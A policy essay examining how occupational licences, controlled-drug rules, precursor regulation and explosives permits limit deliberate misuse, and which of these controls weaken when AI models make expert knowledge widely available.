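# Licensing and credential checks as controls on misuse when AI makes expertise cheap

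## What licences and credential checks do to prevent misuse

A licence is official permission to practise an activity, or to buy, hold or export something, and the authority that grants it can refuse or revoke it. Doctors, pharmacists, airline pilots and commercial users of explosives generally need one. In a credential check, someone verifies that a person is who they claim to be and holds the qualification, role or permission they claim, as when a pharmacist confirms that a prescription came from a real doctor. Governments set up most licences and checks to maintain the quality of work, collect tax or manage trade, but these have also kept some dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them to hurt others.

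Some of the protection against misuse came from the scarcity of expert knowledge rather than from licensing rules. Anyone who wanted that knowledge had to spend years in training or persuade an expert to help. AI models now give a good deal of expert advice to anyone who types a question. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026), an opinion piece on how AI affects professions and public bodies, lists medical diagnoses, contract reviews and audit opinions among the work that models increasingly help to produce. To see which of the protections that relied on scarce experts still hold, it helps to examine how each part of a licensing regime affects a person who means harm.

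### What a harmful act needs

Someone who sets out to do serious harm needs the intent, the knowledge of how to do it, the materials or equipment, and an opportunity to act before anyone intervenes. Criminologists have long disagreed about which of these to target. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief*, describes research that began in the British Home Office in the early 1970s and aimed to reduce opportunities for crime instead of changing the people who commit it. Critics objected that offenders would go elsewhere. Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped*, pointed out that an opportunity is useful only to an offender with the resources to exploit it. Licensing regimes deal mostly with knowledge and materials, both of which can count as such resources.

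The four needs multiply, so a shortage of any one limits the total. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses this structure to model one narrow threat, a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with a given background by the share who have the necessary skill, the share whom existing defences would not stop, and the chance that such a person tries in a given year. Two further terms cover whether the attack spreads and how many people die. Righetti estimated that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning, without new safeguards, would raise the number of people capable of such an attack about elevenfold, from about 89,000 to about 981,000. The estimated chance of a resulting epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, largely because Righetti assumed that most of the newly capable people are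 less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it.

All of these numbers rest on judgement. The eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with wide ranges around both figures. The model's structure is more reliable than these estimates. Better knowledge leads to harm only in proportion to the accompanying intent, materials and opportunity, so a control on any of those still reduces the risk. At least one AI developer reasons the same way about its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's framework, which counts restricted materials and laboratory facilities as barriers to misuse in their own right.

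### The parts of a licensing regime

Misuse here means deliberately using a capability to harm others, as when a nurse poisons a patient. It does not include harm from incompetence, such as a surgeon botching an operation out of ignorance. Licensing regimes deal with both kinds of harm, but usually through different parts of the system.

Training is the first requirement and the most demanding for the applicant. In the United States, the average licence requires 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees, according to R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026). Medical training takes many times longer. Long training puts off people who are impatient or only half committed, and it gives teachers time to notice a student who worries them. It keeps know-how from people who never enrol, but it also teaches it to everyone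 who does, including the occasional insider, a person who misuses access that a licence or job gave them legitimately.

The knowledge exam does less to prevent misuse. It tests whether candidates know enough to do the work safely but doesn't assess their intent, so someone planning a poisoning will pass if they have prepared well. The exam does add delay, because people have to study before they can get restricted materials.

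Vetting, a search of a person's record for signs of danger such as convictions or terrorist links, is the part that bears on intent. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* notes that many American licensing laws include a looser version, a "good moral character" standard. Lawmakers have sometimes used licences to screen for things unrelated to the job. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) repeated examples collected by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn: a 1952 Texas statute that required pharmacists to swear that they were not communists, and a similar rule for boxers and wrestlers in Indiana. Friedman rightly thought the connection to professional skill far-fetched. The oath was also weak protection against sabotage, since a saboteur would have sworn it. A search of records does not depend on the applicant's word, but it finds nothing on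 a person who has not yet done anything.

Controls on materials work differently from the controls described so far. The law allows only certain people to buy, hold, prescribe or dispense a substance, and sellers turn everyone else away, however much they know. Even Friedman, who opposed licensing for doctors, accepted that a register of shops selling firearms might be justified, because it could help keep guns from likely criminals and help the police find out afterwards who had access to them.

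Record-keeping serves that second use by taking away anonymity. Friedman's example was the taxi driver, who is well placed to rob a passenger at night. If the authorities list every driver and put a number in each cab, a victim who remembers the number can identify the driver. Records make it harder to get away with a crime and discourage people who care about being caught, but they do little against someone who expects to die in the attack.

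The threat of losing a licence also deters misuse, and it deters more when the licence is worth more. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) assembled survey data on 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. A worker who could lose those extra earnings has a reason to refuse a suspicious request. The threat affects people without a licence only through the professionals whose help they need.

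### Knowledge certified and access granted

A licence certifies that the holder knows something, and it grants access to an activity or a material that is closed to others. Governments can separate these two functions by using milder forms of regulation. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines certification as a rule that protects a job title but leaves anyone free to do the work, and registration as a compulsory listing of those who do the work, with no particular qualifications required. Certification attests only to knowledge. A certified public accountant has passed an exam, for example, but in most American states in Friedman's day anyone could practise accountancy without the title.

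When AI makes expertise easy to get, the knowledge that a licence certifies becomes less of a barrier to misuse, but licences still control access. A person may get a correct diagnosis and the name of the right drug from an AI model but still need a doctor to prescribe it. In Lovén's phrase, "the credential still binds". He adds that when a model drafts what a professional signs, licensing law has no way to describe what the professional is vouching for. That is a problem for quality control, but the signature keeps some value for misuse control as long as an identifiable person with a career at stake actually looks at the request. It loses that value if signing becomes automatic.

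Licences can also define access more narrowly than they do in most professions. Lovén observes that aviation separates the pilot's certificate from the type rating, which covers a particular kind of aircraft. Licensing rules designed to prevent misuse might similarly require specific permission for the few dangerous materials and none for the rest.

### Why misuse control is mostly a by-product

Economists have argued about the purpose of licensing for more than sixty years but have said little about deliberate harm. The classic defence is Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Arrow argued that patients cannot test a treatment before buying it, and that serious illness is too rare in one life for them to learn from experience. The doctor knows far more about the likely results, and patients cannot easily judge what that knowledge is worth, because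 anyone who knew enough to value it would already have it. Patients therefore have to trust their doctors, and strict entry requirements reduce their uncertainty about whom they are trusting. Arrow found this explanation more convincing than the idea that doctors were a monopoly trying to raise their own incomes. He conceded in a footnote that licences guarantee only training, not that a doctor will keep performing well as medicine changes.

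Friedman had made the monopoly case a year earlier. He argued that an occupation's members, and hardly ever its mistreated customers, press for licensing, and that the members then control who gets in. Gellhorn had found that three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted only of practitioners. Friedman also noted that although doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained physicians to practise in the next five years as in the previous five. He took this as a sign that the profession had raised its requirements to keep the refugees out. He thought certification would serve consumers nearly as well, because it would tell them who is qualified and let them choose.

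Arrow and Friedman disagree about how much certification helps a buyer who cannot judge the work. Arrow thought this depended on how hard the choice is and how bad the mistakes are, and that for medicine there was a social consensus against leaving the choice to consumers. Friedman thought that people who knowingly pick an uncertified practitioner have no grounds for complaint.

Misuse does not fit that dispute well, because the victim of a poisoning took no part in the sale of the poison and consented to nothing. The case falls under harm to third parties, the one argument for licensing that Friedman thought had some appeal. His example was an incompetent doctor who sets off an epidemic. Certification does not help here, because people without a certificate remain free to act. The Center for Growth and Opportunity recommends that states consider replacing mandatory licences with voluntary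 certificates. That seems to lose nothing in security for hairdressers, but for people who handle dangerous materials it would remove the power to refuse access, which is the part of licensing that matters against misuse.

The history partly supports both Arrow and Friedman. Carollo and colleagues traced licensing laws for more than 250 American occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed an occupation sooner, and more of them did so, when a worker's mistakes could seriously harm consumers. They were also more likely to regulate when immigration brought in new competitors, and the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by over 20 percentage points within five years. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) describes the result as a coalition of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the moralists and smugglers who both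 supported limits on alcohol. One group wants to protect customers from bad work and the other wants less competition, but neither is trying to identify customers who plan to harm others.

### What the studies of licensing measure

Research since Arrow and Friedman has mostly tested whether licensing raises quality enough to justify its cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) looks at occupations that some states license and others do not, and estimates that licensing reduces the total benefit to workers and customers by 12% on average. Customers seem to value licensing, but their greater willingness to pay offsets only about 80% of the rise in prices, so they end up worse off. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies transactions on a large website for home improvement services. Stricter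 licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with greater customer satisfaction.

There is also good evidence that licensing can prevent harm. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used differences in when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by 7 to 8%. Arrow's argument is strongest in conditions like these, because the stakes were high and the least trained midwives presumably knew very little. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate does not cover occupations such as medicine and pharmacy, because every American state now licenses them, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison.

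None of this work measures malice. *Appendix C*, from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing rules, lists earlier studies whose outcomes include consumer complaints about estate agents, pupils' test scores, dental health, and deaths and malpractice suits among the patients of nurse practitioners. These outcomes measure competence, and they would not visibly change if a rule stopped one poisoner in twenty years or let one through. The finding that a licence adds little to quality is therefore weak evidence about its value against misuse, and the midwives' success is also weak evidence that licensing stops people who mean harm.

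### Which parts depend on scarce expertise

Training and exams keep dangerous knowledge from outsiders only while formal training is the practical way to get it. AI advice weakens them as barriers to misuse, even where they still protect against incompetence. The effect is uneven because some know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice or from one another and can't easily write it down. Scarcity also gave experts the chance to refuse. A chemist asked for help might refuse or call the police, but someone who can ask an AI model instead doesn't need to approach a chemist.

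Vetting people when they enter a profession depends on expertise being scarce. Authorities check the records of applicants, and a person who can learn enough without joining the profession has less reason to apply. That person still has to be vetted if vetting is a condition for buying a material or entering a site. The threat of losing a licence could also weaken, but more slowly. Lovén expects the prices that professionals charge to come under political pressure as the cost of producing their judgements collapses, and if a licence brings in less money, losing it is a smaller penalty.

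Material controls and record-keeping do not depend on expertise being scarce. A seller who must see a permit before handing over a controlled chemical can turn away a buyer without one, whether the buyer learned chemistry at a university or from an AI model. These controls can fail for other reasons, such as theft, forged permits or a switch to an unrestricted material.

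## Drugs released only through licensed professionals

Prescription drugs are the most familiar case of a material control. The United States has its strictest rules for controlled drugs, which it restricts because people abuse them or become dependent on them. Several people handle a controlled drug before it reaches a patient, and most of them have some duty to check the next person in line.

### From the factory to the patient

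The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse. Schedule I covers drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and doctors can't prescribe them. Schedule II covers medicines with a high risk of abuse, including oxycodone and fentanyl, and patients need a new prescription for every supply. Scheduling catches misusers only indirectly, by determining how strict the later checks are. None of those checks apply to a substance that officials have not listed.

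Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the Controlled Substances Act. They may supply these drugs only to one another until the drugs reach a patient. The DEA also sets yearly production quotas for the most restricted drugs. Registration keeps out strangers posing as suppliers and helps investigators trace a missing shipment to its last holder. It does not stop a registered doctor who turns dishonest, although the DEA can suspend or revoke the doctor's registration after someone discovers the misconduct.

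The next check is the prescription. Under federal rules, a doctor may prescribe a controlled drug only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice. A doctor who examines the patient may notice that the symptoms don't match the patient's account. But doctors depend heavily on what patients tell them, especially about pain, which no test measures well.

Pharmacists have a "corresponding responsibility" under the same rule. If they knowingly fill a prescription that has no real medical purpose, they face the same penalties as the doctor who wrote it. The pharmacy is the only point where a second professional reviews the doctor's decision, so this check can catch dishonest doctors as well as dishonest patients. A pharmacist may notice that one doctor's patients all bring in the same prescription, and calling the doctor's office exposes some forgeries. But the pharmacist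 has not examined the patient, earns money from the sale, and may leave someone in pain by refusing.

Wholesalers must have a system for spotting pharmacy orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, and must report them to the DEA. This can expose a pharmacy that buys far more than its legitimate customers could need, but only if the wholesaler is willing to report a pharmacy that pays it. The wholesaler McKesson settled a case for $150 million in 2017 in which the Justice Department said the company had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado over five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

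### Prescription databases

A doctor cannot tell from a short appointment whether other doctors have already prescribed the patient the same drug. American states therefore set up prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that record the controlled drugs each patient has received. Doctors and pharmacists can check these records before they prescribe or dispense.

Most research on these databases concerns people who take opioids themselves or resell them, rather than people who want to harm someone else. But a poisoner seeking a controlled drug from a pharmacy would have to get past the same professionals, so the research gives some idea of how well they recognise false requests.

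The best-known study, *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018), used claims from Medicare Part D, the public drug insurance for older and disabled Americans, to compare states that changed their database rules with states that did not. Databases that doctors could choose to consult had no effect on the measures of opioid misuse. Where states required doctors to check, the share of opioid users who got prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Some of these patients had several doctors for good medical reasons, so the effect on people who were deceiving their doctors may have been larger.

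Voluntary databases probably failed because so few providers used them. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* notes that only a small share of providers looked up patients' histories, even in states that placed no limits on access. In an earlier conference version of their study, Carey and Buchmueller (2016) pointed out that many of the opioids sold on the street had come from legitimate prescriptions by well-meaning professionals. These doctors lacked information, and many didn't seek it until the law required them to.

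The scope of the duty also matters. Buchmueller and Carey found stronger effects where doctors had to check in a broad range of circumstances than where they had to check only when suspicious. This makes sense because a patient with a convincing story does not arouse suspicion, and a broader rule relies less on the doctor's ability to spot a liar.

*Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* found a similar result using a different measure, admissions to treatment for drug abuse. Having a database made no substantial difference by itself, but mandatory checks were associated with fewer admissions, especially among people aged 18 to 24. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies cover quite different groups of people.

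The effect on deaths is less clear. *Research on Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*, a literature digest from Drug Policy Facts, describes mixed results for fatal overdoses, even where checks are mandatory. Studies may disagree because patients cross state lines. Avilova (2018) suggests that policy differences between neighbouring states cause such spillovers. Another possible reason is that people who lose a prescription may turn to an illegal supply, which is often more dangerous.

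### When the licensed professional is the danger

All these checks work best when the doctor is honest. In the 2000s, clinics that became known as "pill mills" sold opioids or prescriptions for them to almost anyone who could pay. Their doctors had the required licences and registrations, and their patients got real prescriptions. The clinics were most concentrated in Florida, which had 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices in 2010 (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014, *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes*).

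Florida then required pain clinics to register, barred most doctors from dispensing the strongest opioids themselves, and raided clinics together with federal agents. Johnson and colleagues found that the rate of deaths involving oxycodone fell by 52% between 2010 and 2012. Their study had no comparison state, and the maker of OxyContin, a widely abused brand of oxycodone, changed the pill in the same period, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the clinic laws. But such a large, quick fall is plausible when a few sellers account for so much of the supply. The authorities could find the doctors in purchasing records that wholesalers were already sending to the DEA, without having to identify thousands of dishonest patients.

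Doctors who prescribe improperly are harder to prosecute than to find, because poor medical judgment can look like a crime. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew a prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. The ruling protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but it also makes enforcement depend more on licensing boards and the DEA, which can withdraw a doctor's permission to prescribe without proving a crime.

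Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, is a much clearer case of misuse. A court convicted him in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients with an opioid. A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith identified 215 victims in its first report in 2002 and later put the total at about 250. His licence let him obtain the drug, helped him gain his patients' trust and allowed him to certify many of their deaths as natural.

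In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to get an opioid for his own use, but the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, let him keep practising. In March 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice reported that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated but closed the case without checking whether he had a criminal record. He killed three more people before the police arrested him that September, after a victim's daughter challenged a forged will.

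Each of the controls on Shipman had a gap. Vetting had turned up a relevant conviction, but nobody acted on it years later, when it would have mattered most. Pharmacists filled his prescriptions because they came from a respected local doctor. Deaths and drug purchases were both recorded, but nobody compared the records. After the inquiry, the Health Act 2006 created "accountable officers", senior staff in health organisations who monitor how their colleagues use controlled drugs, including colleagues whom everyone trusts. AI advice would probably have helped Shipman little, since his training already covered what he needed to know.

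### What people do when a drug becomes harder to get

Restricting one drug can push people to another, which criminologists call displacement and economists call substitution. The best-studied example is OxyContin, whose manufacturer replaced the original pill in 2010 with one that was harder to abuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where many people had abused OxyContin before the change with states where few had. In the first group, OxyContin abuse fell more, but heroin deaths rose much faster, starting soon after the new pill arrived. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the switch to heroin could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in American heroin deaths after 2010.

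The comparison between states makes it less likely that a nationwide trend in heroin explains the result. The upper estimate is less certain, because states with a lot of OxyContin abuse may also have differed in other ways, such as their heroin supply. Even so, the study is a reason not to judge a control by how much it reduces use of the restricted product.

British experience with paracetamol, a common over-the-counter painkiller, suggests that a control can reduce deaths without licensing buyers or checking their identity. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack, mainly to reduce deaths from overdose. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol on Poisoning Deaths and Liver Transplant Activity in England and Wales*, examined quarterly deaths from 1993 to 2009. Suicides and deaths of undetermined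 intent involving paracetamol fell by an estimated 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths over eleven years. Deaths from other poisons did not rise to offset this.

The study used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened with a projection of the earlier trend. It had no separate control group, so some other change around 1998 could have contributed. Hawton and colleagues allowed for the general decline in suicide and still found most of the effect. The study's other evidence was weaker. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell, but the number of transplants did not clearly fall.

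The contrast between the two drugs probably depends largely on who wanted them. Someone dependent on opioids needs a supply every day and will keep looking for one. Many people who take an overdose act in a short crisis, often with whatever is at home, so a small obstacle can delay them long enough for the crisis to pass. A person planning to poison someone else may have weeks to prepare, so pack limits alone probably offer little protection against poisoners.

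### Precursors and the search for substitutes

Makers of illegal drugs are even more persistent, and they need precursors rather than a doctor. Precursors are chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be made into illegal drugs. The United States and the European Union require many traders in these chemicals to register or hold a licence, keep records, check their customers and report suspicious transactions.

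An American operation in 1995 shows that such controls can have large but brief effects. That May, the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects using prices, hospital records and arrests, with Californian data for many of them. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. They found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

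The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months, as the makers found other sources. This was perhaps the most successful disruption of a drug supply that researchers have measured, but the government would have had to keep finding new bottlenecks to maintain the benefits.

Congress later restricted retail sales through the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which put certain cold medicines behind the counter, limited purchases and required buyers to show identification and sign a log. *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient Show Varied Impact on Domestic Drug Labs* (US Government Accountability Office, 2013) reports that police discovered fewer illegal laboratories after federal and state restrictions began, but that the number rose again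 after 2007 as producers adapted. Large producers in Mexico, where US retail limits did not apply, supplied much of the market.

In Europe, producers have adapted by making "designer precursors", close relatives of the listed chemicals that have no known lawful use outside research. These began to appear around 2010. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), they made up about 90% of the key precursors that authorities seized in the EU in 2023. Seizures of designer precursors rose from 18 tonnes in 2012 to 131 tonnes in 2023, with large swings in between.

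The EU had long controlled the main amphetamine precursor, so producers switched to a related chemical that wasn't listed. The EU listed that chemical in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. By 2018 a second substitute had replaced it, and producers moved on to a third before the second was listed. The EU listed both in 2020, seizures of both fell, and further substitutes followed. According to the European Commission, listing a substance can easily take a year, which is longer than it takes to design a new one.

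The original controls had some effect. Producers switched because they could no longer easily buy the listed chemicals, and making substitutes presumably takes money and effort. But the controls haven't kept amphetamine off the market, and lawful traders bear the costs of each new rule long after producers have adapted to it. The Commission cites a study of American methamphetamine controls whose title describes this problem, *Temporary Gains and Permanent Costs* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2025).

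Designer precursors also get around suspicious-transaction reports, in which a seller tells the authorities that a purchase or attempted purchase looks suspicious. A firm that makes a designer precursor for criminals will not report its own sales. Reporting has gaps even for traditional precursors. In 2023, EU authorities received 324 reports but made about 1,900 seizures of these chemicals after they had been diverted from legal trade. Three countries received roughly two-thirds of the reports, and seven received none. Smugglers can also choose where to enter the EU. About 40% of the key precursors seized that year were stopped at an EU border outside their destination country.

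The EU still adds substances to its controls individually. In 2026 it added nine precursors, eight linked to synthetic stimulants called cathinones and one to amphetamine. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA 2026) had assessed all nine in 2025, and the controls applied from 18 September 2026. Illicit producers had at least eight months after the assessments to look for alternatives, part of which was a transition period meant for lawful industry.

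The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, is more ambitious. It would merge the two existing laws, create a separate category for designer precursors and move licences and records to a central electronic system. Officials could list a whole family of chemicals before criminals start using its members. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, attributes the proposal to the problems that changing drug markets have caused for a system based on individual substances. In its impact assessment, the Commission compared a narrower version, covering roughly 100 to 200 substances, with a broader one covering 300 to 400.

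Banning wider families of chemicals blocks more substitutes but also restricts more legitimate research. The proposal tries to limit that harm by letting researchers and companies use the chemicals if they notify the authorities or obtain a licence. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the ban and these exemptions in November 2026, by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They also wanted online marketplaces to check that sellers are authorised before a listing appears, and traders to report suspicious deals in chemicals that the rules do not list.

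Some evidence suggests that listing drugs by family slows the search for new substitutes, though this doesn't necessarily reduce supply. The United States controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and China did so in 2019. The Commission cites testimony from the US Justice Department that new variants then appeared much more slowly. But deaths from illegally made fentanyl kept rising for several years because traffickers could keep selling the versions they already had.

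### When AI gives the advice or renews the prescription

Most people who ask an AI model about a drug have good reasons, and many will be safer for knowing the answer. They still need a prescription to get a controlled drug, but the advice weakens one part of the doctor's check. Doctors sometimes recognise a false request because the patient's account makes no medical sense, and an AI model can help someone give a more convincing account. Checks that rely on records are less vulnerable to this. A prescription database shows the same history however well the patient describes the pain, which strengthens the case for requiring doctors to consult it every time.

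AI may do more to help people who avoid the prescription system altogether. Finding a substitute for a listed precursor takes chemical expertise, and if AI makes that expertise easier to get, producers could find substitutes sooner after each new control. This is an inference, as no study has measured the effect. Regulators could use similar tools to predict which chemicals producers will try next, but they would gain little if listing each one still took a year. Listing chemicals by family suits this situation better because it depends less on how quickly regulators respond to each substitute.

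In January 2026 Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its usual rules for the trial. The system covers about 190 common medicines, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone.

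These limits keep the risk of misuse low. A human doctor has already made the first decision to prescribe, the pilot excludes the drugs most attractive to abusers, and a pharmacist still dispenses the medicine. But many ordinary medicines are dangerous to people who shouldn't take them, and someone could still obtain one by posing as a patient or collecting medicine that a relative no longer takes. A doctor who knows the family might notice this, although doctors already review many routine renewals only briefly.

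Software could be better than doctors at the dull parts of the job. The voluntary databases did nothing because busy people didn't look at them. A program can check every patient's record every time and keep a complete log for investigators. The danger is that a trick that fools an automated system may work on every request until the company finds the weakness, whereas someone who fools one doctor has to start again with the next.

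Automation also removes a doctor whose career is at risk. Doctronic can lose Utah's permission and has malpractice insurance, which gives it reasons to protect patients. But malpractice insurance mostly concerns incompetence, and the insurer might never learn of a renewal that harms someone other than the patient.

Federal law limits how far a state can go in letting AI prescribe drugs, because only a practitioner registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration may prescribe controlled ones. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. If Congress extended that to opioids, the software would need access to prescription databases and a way to confirm the identity of the person asking, and pharmacists would be the last people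 who could refuse to supply the drugs.

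## Licences and reporting duties for buyers of explosives

People could find instructions for making bombs long before they could ask an AI model. *The Anarchist Cookbook*, an American manual with a chapter on explosives, went on sale in 1971, and websites and videos later spread similar material more widely. Some countries prosecute people who teach bomb-making, but they cannot recall a text that thousands of people have copied. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), written by a committee of experts for the US government, notes that would-be bombers could easily find how-to guides online. Lack of practical skill still stops some of them, but governments cannot keep the instructions secret, so they have had to rely mainly on controlling materials.

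Mines and demolition firms buy finished explosives such as dynamite. Shops sell fireworks, as well as gunpowder for people who load their own ammunition. Some bombers make explosives at home from precursor chemicals, which have lawful uses in farming, cleaning and hobbies. Most governments control finished explosives far more strictly than fireworks, gunpowder or precursors.

### American licences for finished explosives

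A US federal law of 1970 required a licence or permit to trade explosives between states. Until 2003, it let people buy explosives such as dynamite within one state by showing identification and signing a form declaring, among other things, that they were over 21 and had no serious criminal conviction. Some states required little more. The seller kept the form, and federal authorities did not learn of the sale at the time. Manufacturers counted more than 47,000 of these sales within states in 1993.

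The National Research Council's *Limiting Criminal Access to Explosives and Precursor Chemicals* (1998) called federal law "largely ineffective" at keeping explosives from criminals. State laws varied. California required a permit and a week's wait, while Utah had no purchase rules of its own, so a criminal could buy explosives in a lenient state and use them elsewhere.

Countries with stricter rules had better results in controlling finished explosives. In Great Britain, buyers needed a police certificate, and the police checked their criminal records and storage. The National Research Council found few British incidents involving commercial high explosives. In Northern Ireland, the police escorted explosives to the site and watched the licensed blaster use them. Israel had almost no criminal bombings with commercial high explosives. Bombings continued in Northern Ireland and Israel with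 explosives from other sources. Bombers in Northern Ireland smuggled commercial explosives in from abroad, and those in Israel made their own or used stolen military ones.

From 1980, Switzerland required buyers of explosives to pay for and complete a training course before they could get a licence, but it did not check their backgrounds. Most individual users then left the market to professional blasters, and bombings fell significantly at about the same time. This account, from a Swiss police scientist, doesn't rule out other causes, but it suggests that a training requirement can deter casual misusers even without testing their intentions.

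The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 closed a gap in American law by requiring buyers to hold a federal licence or permit even for a sale within one state. The requirement took effect in May 2003. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) checks the backgrounds of the people who run a licensed business and of employees who handle explosives. Occasional buyers can get a limited permit that allows up to six purchases a year in their own state.

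The Act left large exceptions, mostly for gun owners, who can still buy ordinary amounts of black powder for antique firearms, and smokeless powder for ammunition, without a federal explosives permit. These exceptions matter because most American bombers don't make their own explosives. The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018), the concluding chapter of the same report, found that a substantial majority of explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or the contents of fireworks. The committee thought this might be because these materials are easy to buy legally.

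The figure does not show that the 2002 Act failed, because it combines dynamite, which the Act controls, with powders that the Act largely exempts. But even perfect control of precursors would leave most American bombers with the explosives they already use. The two brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260, used powder from fireworks.

### Weak American controls on precursors

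American rules for precursors deal mainly with factories, warehouses and bulk transport. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began to enforce the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required high-risk sites to protect their chemicals from theft. The department also checked staff and some visitors against the terrorist watch list. The rules applied only above certain thresholds, and the National Academies found that the threshold for at least one important precursor exempted most products sold in shops.

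In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for these rules lapse. Inspectors could no longer require some 3,200 sites to maintain their security measures, and the department stopped screening staff. Companies could maintain the measures voluntarily, and many presumably did, but they could not search the terrorist watch list themselves.

Congress also tried to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that Timothy McVeigh used in the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in 1995. In 2008 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers. The department proposed detailed rules in 2011, but in 2018 the National Academies found the programme still unfinished and in dispute. Some states had introduced their own controls, which differed enough to confuse sellers.

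The committee found that oversight was weakest among retailers, especially online ones. Online sellers never meet the buyer, often don't know what the chemical is for, and cannot see what the buyer has ordered elsewhere. Even manufacturers lose track of their products. None of the American producers of ammonium nitrate sold it to makers of exploding targets, but the target makers' kits contained it, and the committee could not find out how it got there.

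Exploding targets are sold for shooting practice as kits of separately packed ingredients with mixing instructions. ATF does not regulate their sale because the unmixed ingredients do not count as explosives under federal law. Its rules also do not cover customers who mix a kit for their own use, because they are not trading in explosives. Only some states have restricted the kits. An attacker used them in bombs in New York and New Jersey in 2016. There seems to be little reason to require a federal permit to buy a finished explosive but not to buy a kit designed to make one.

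### How the European regulation works

The European Union concentrates on the point of sale, where American controls are weakest. Its *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced a looser 2013 law and has applied since February 2021.

The regulation sorts precursors into two lists. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted precursors above set concentrations. They can still buy reportable precursors, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases. Restricting a chemical requires full legislation, but the European Commission can add one to the reportable list through a shortened procedure, so the EU can start monitoring a new threat before it has agreed on any restriction.

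Each country then decides whether to allow exceptions for private buyers. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in at least 17 countries, including France, Italy, Poland and Norway, which follows the regulation without being an EU member. Eight others, including Sweden and the Netherlands, issue licences for some or all of the restricted chemicals. Sweden licenses four of them and Portugal one.

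An applicant for a licence must show a real need and a lawful purpose. The authorities also consider how the applicant will store the chemical and whether a weaker product or a different substance would do the same job. According to EUbusiness, the authorities must run a security screening that includes a criminal background check. They must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's intentions, and they can suspend or revoke a licence later.

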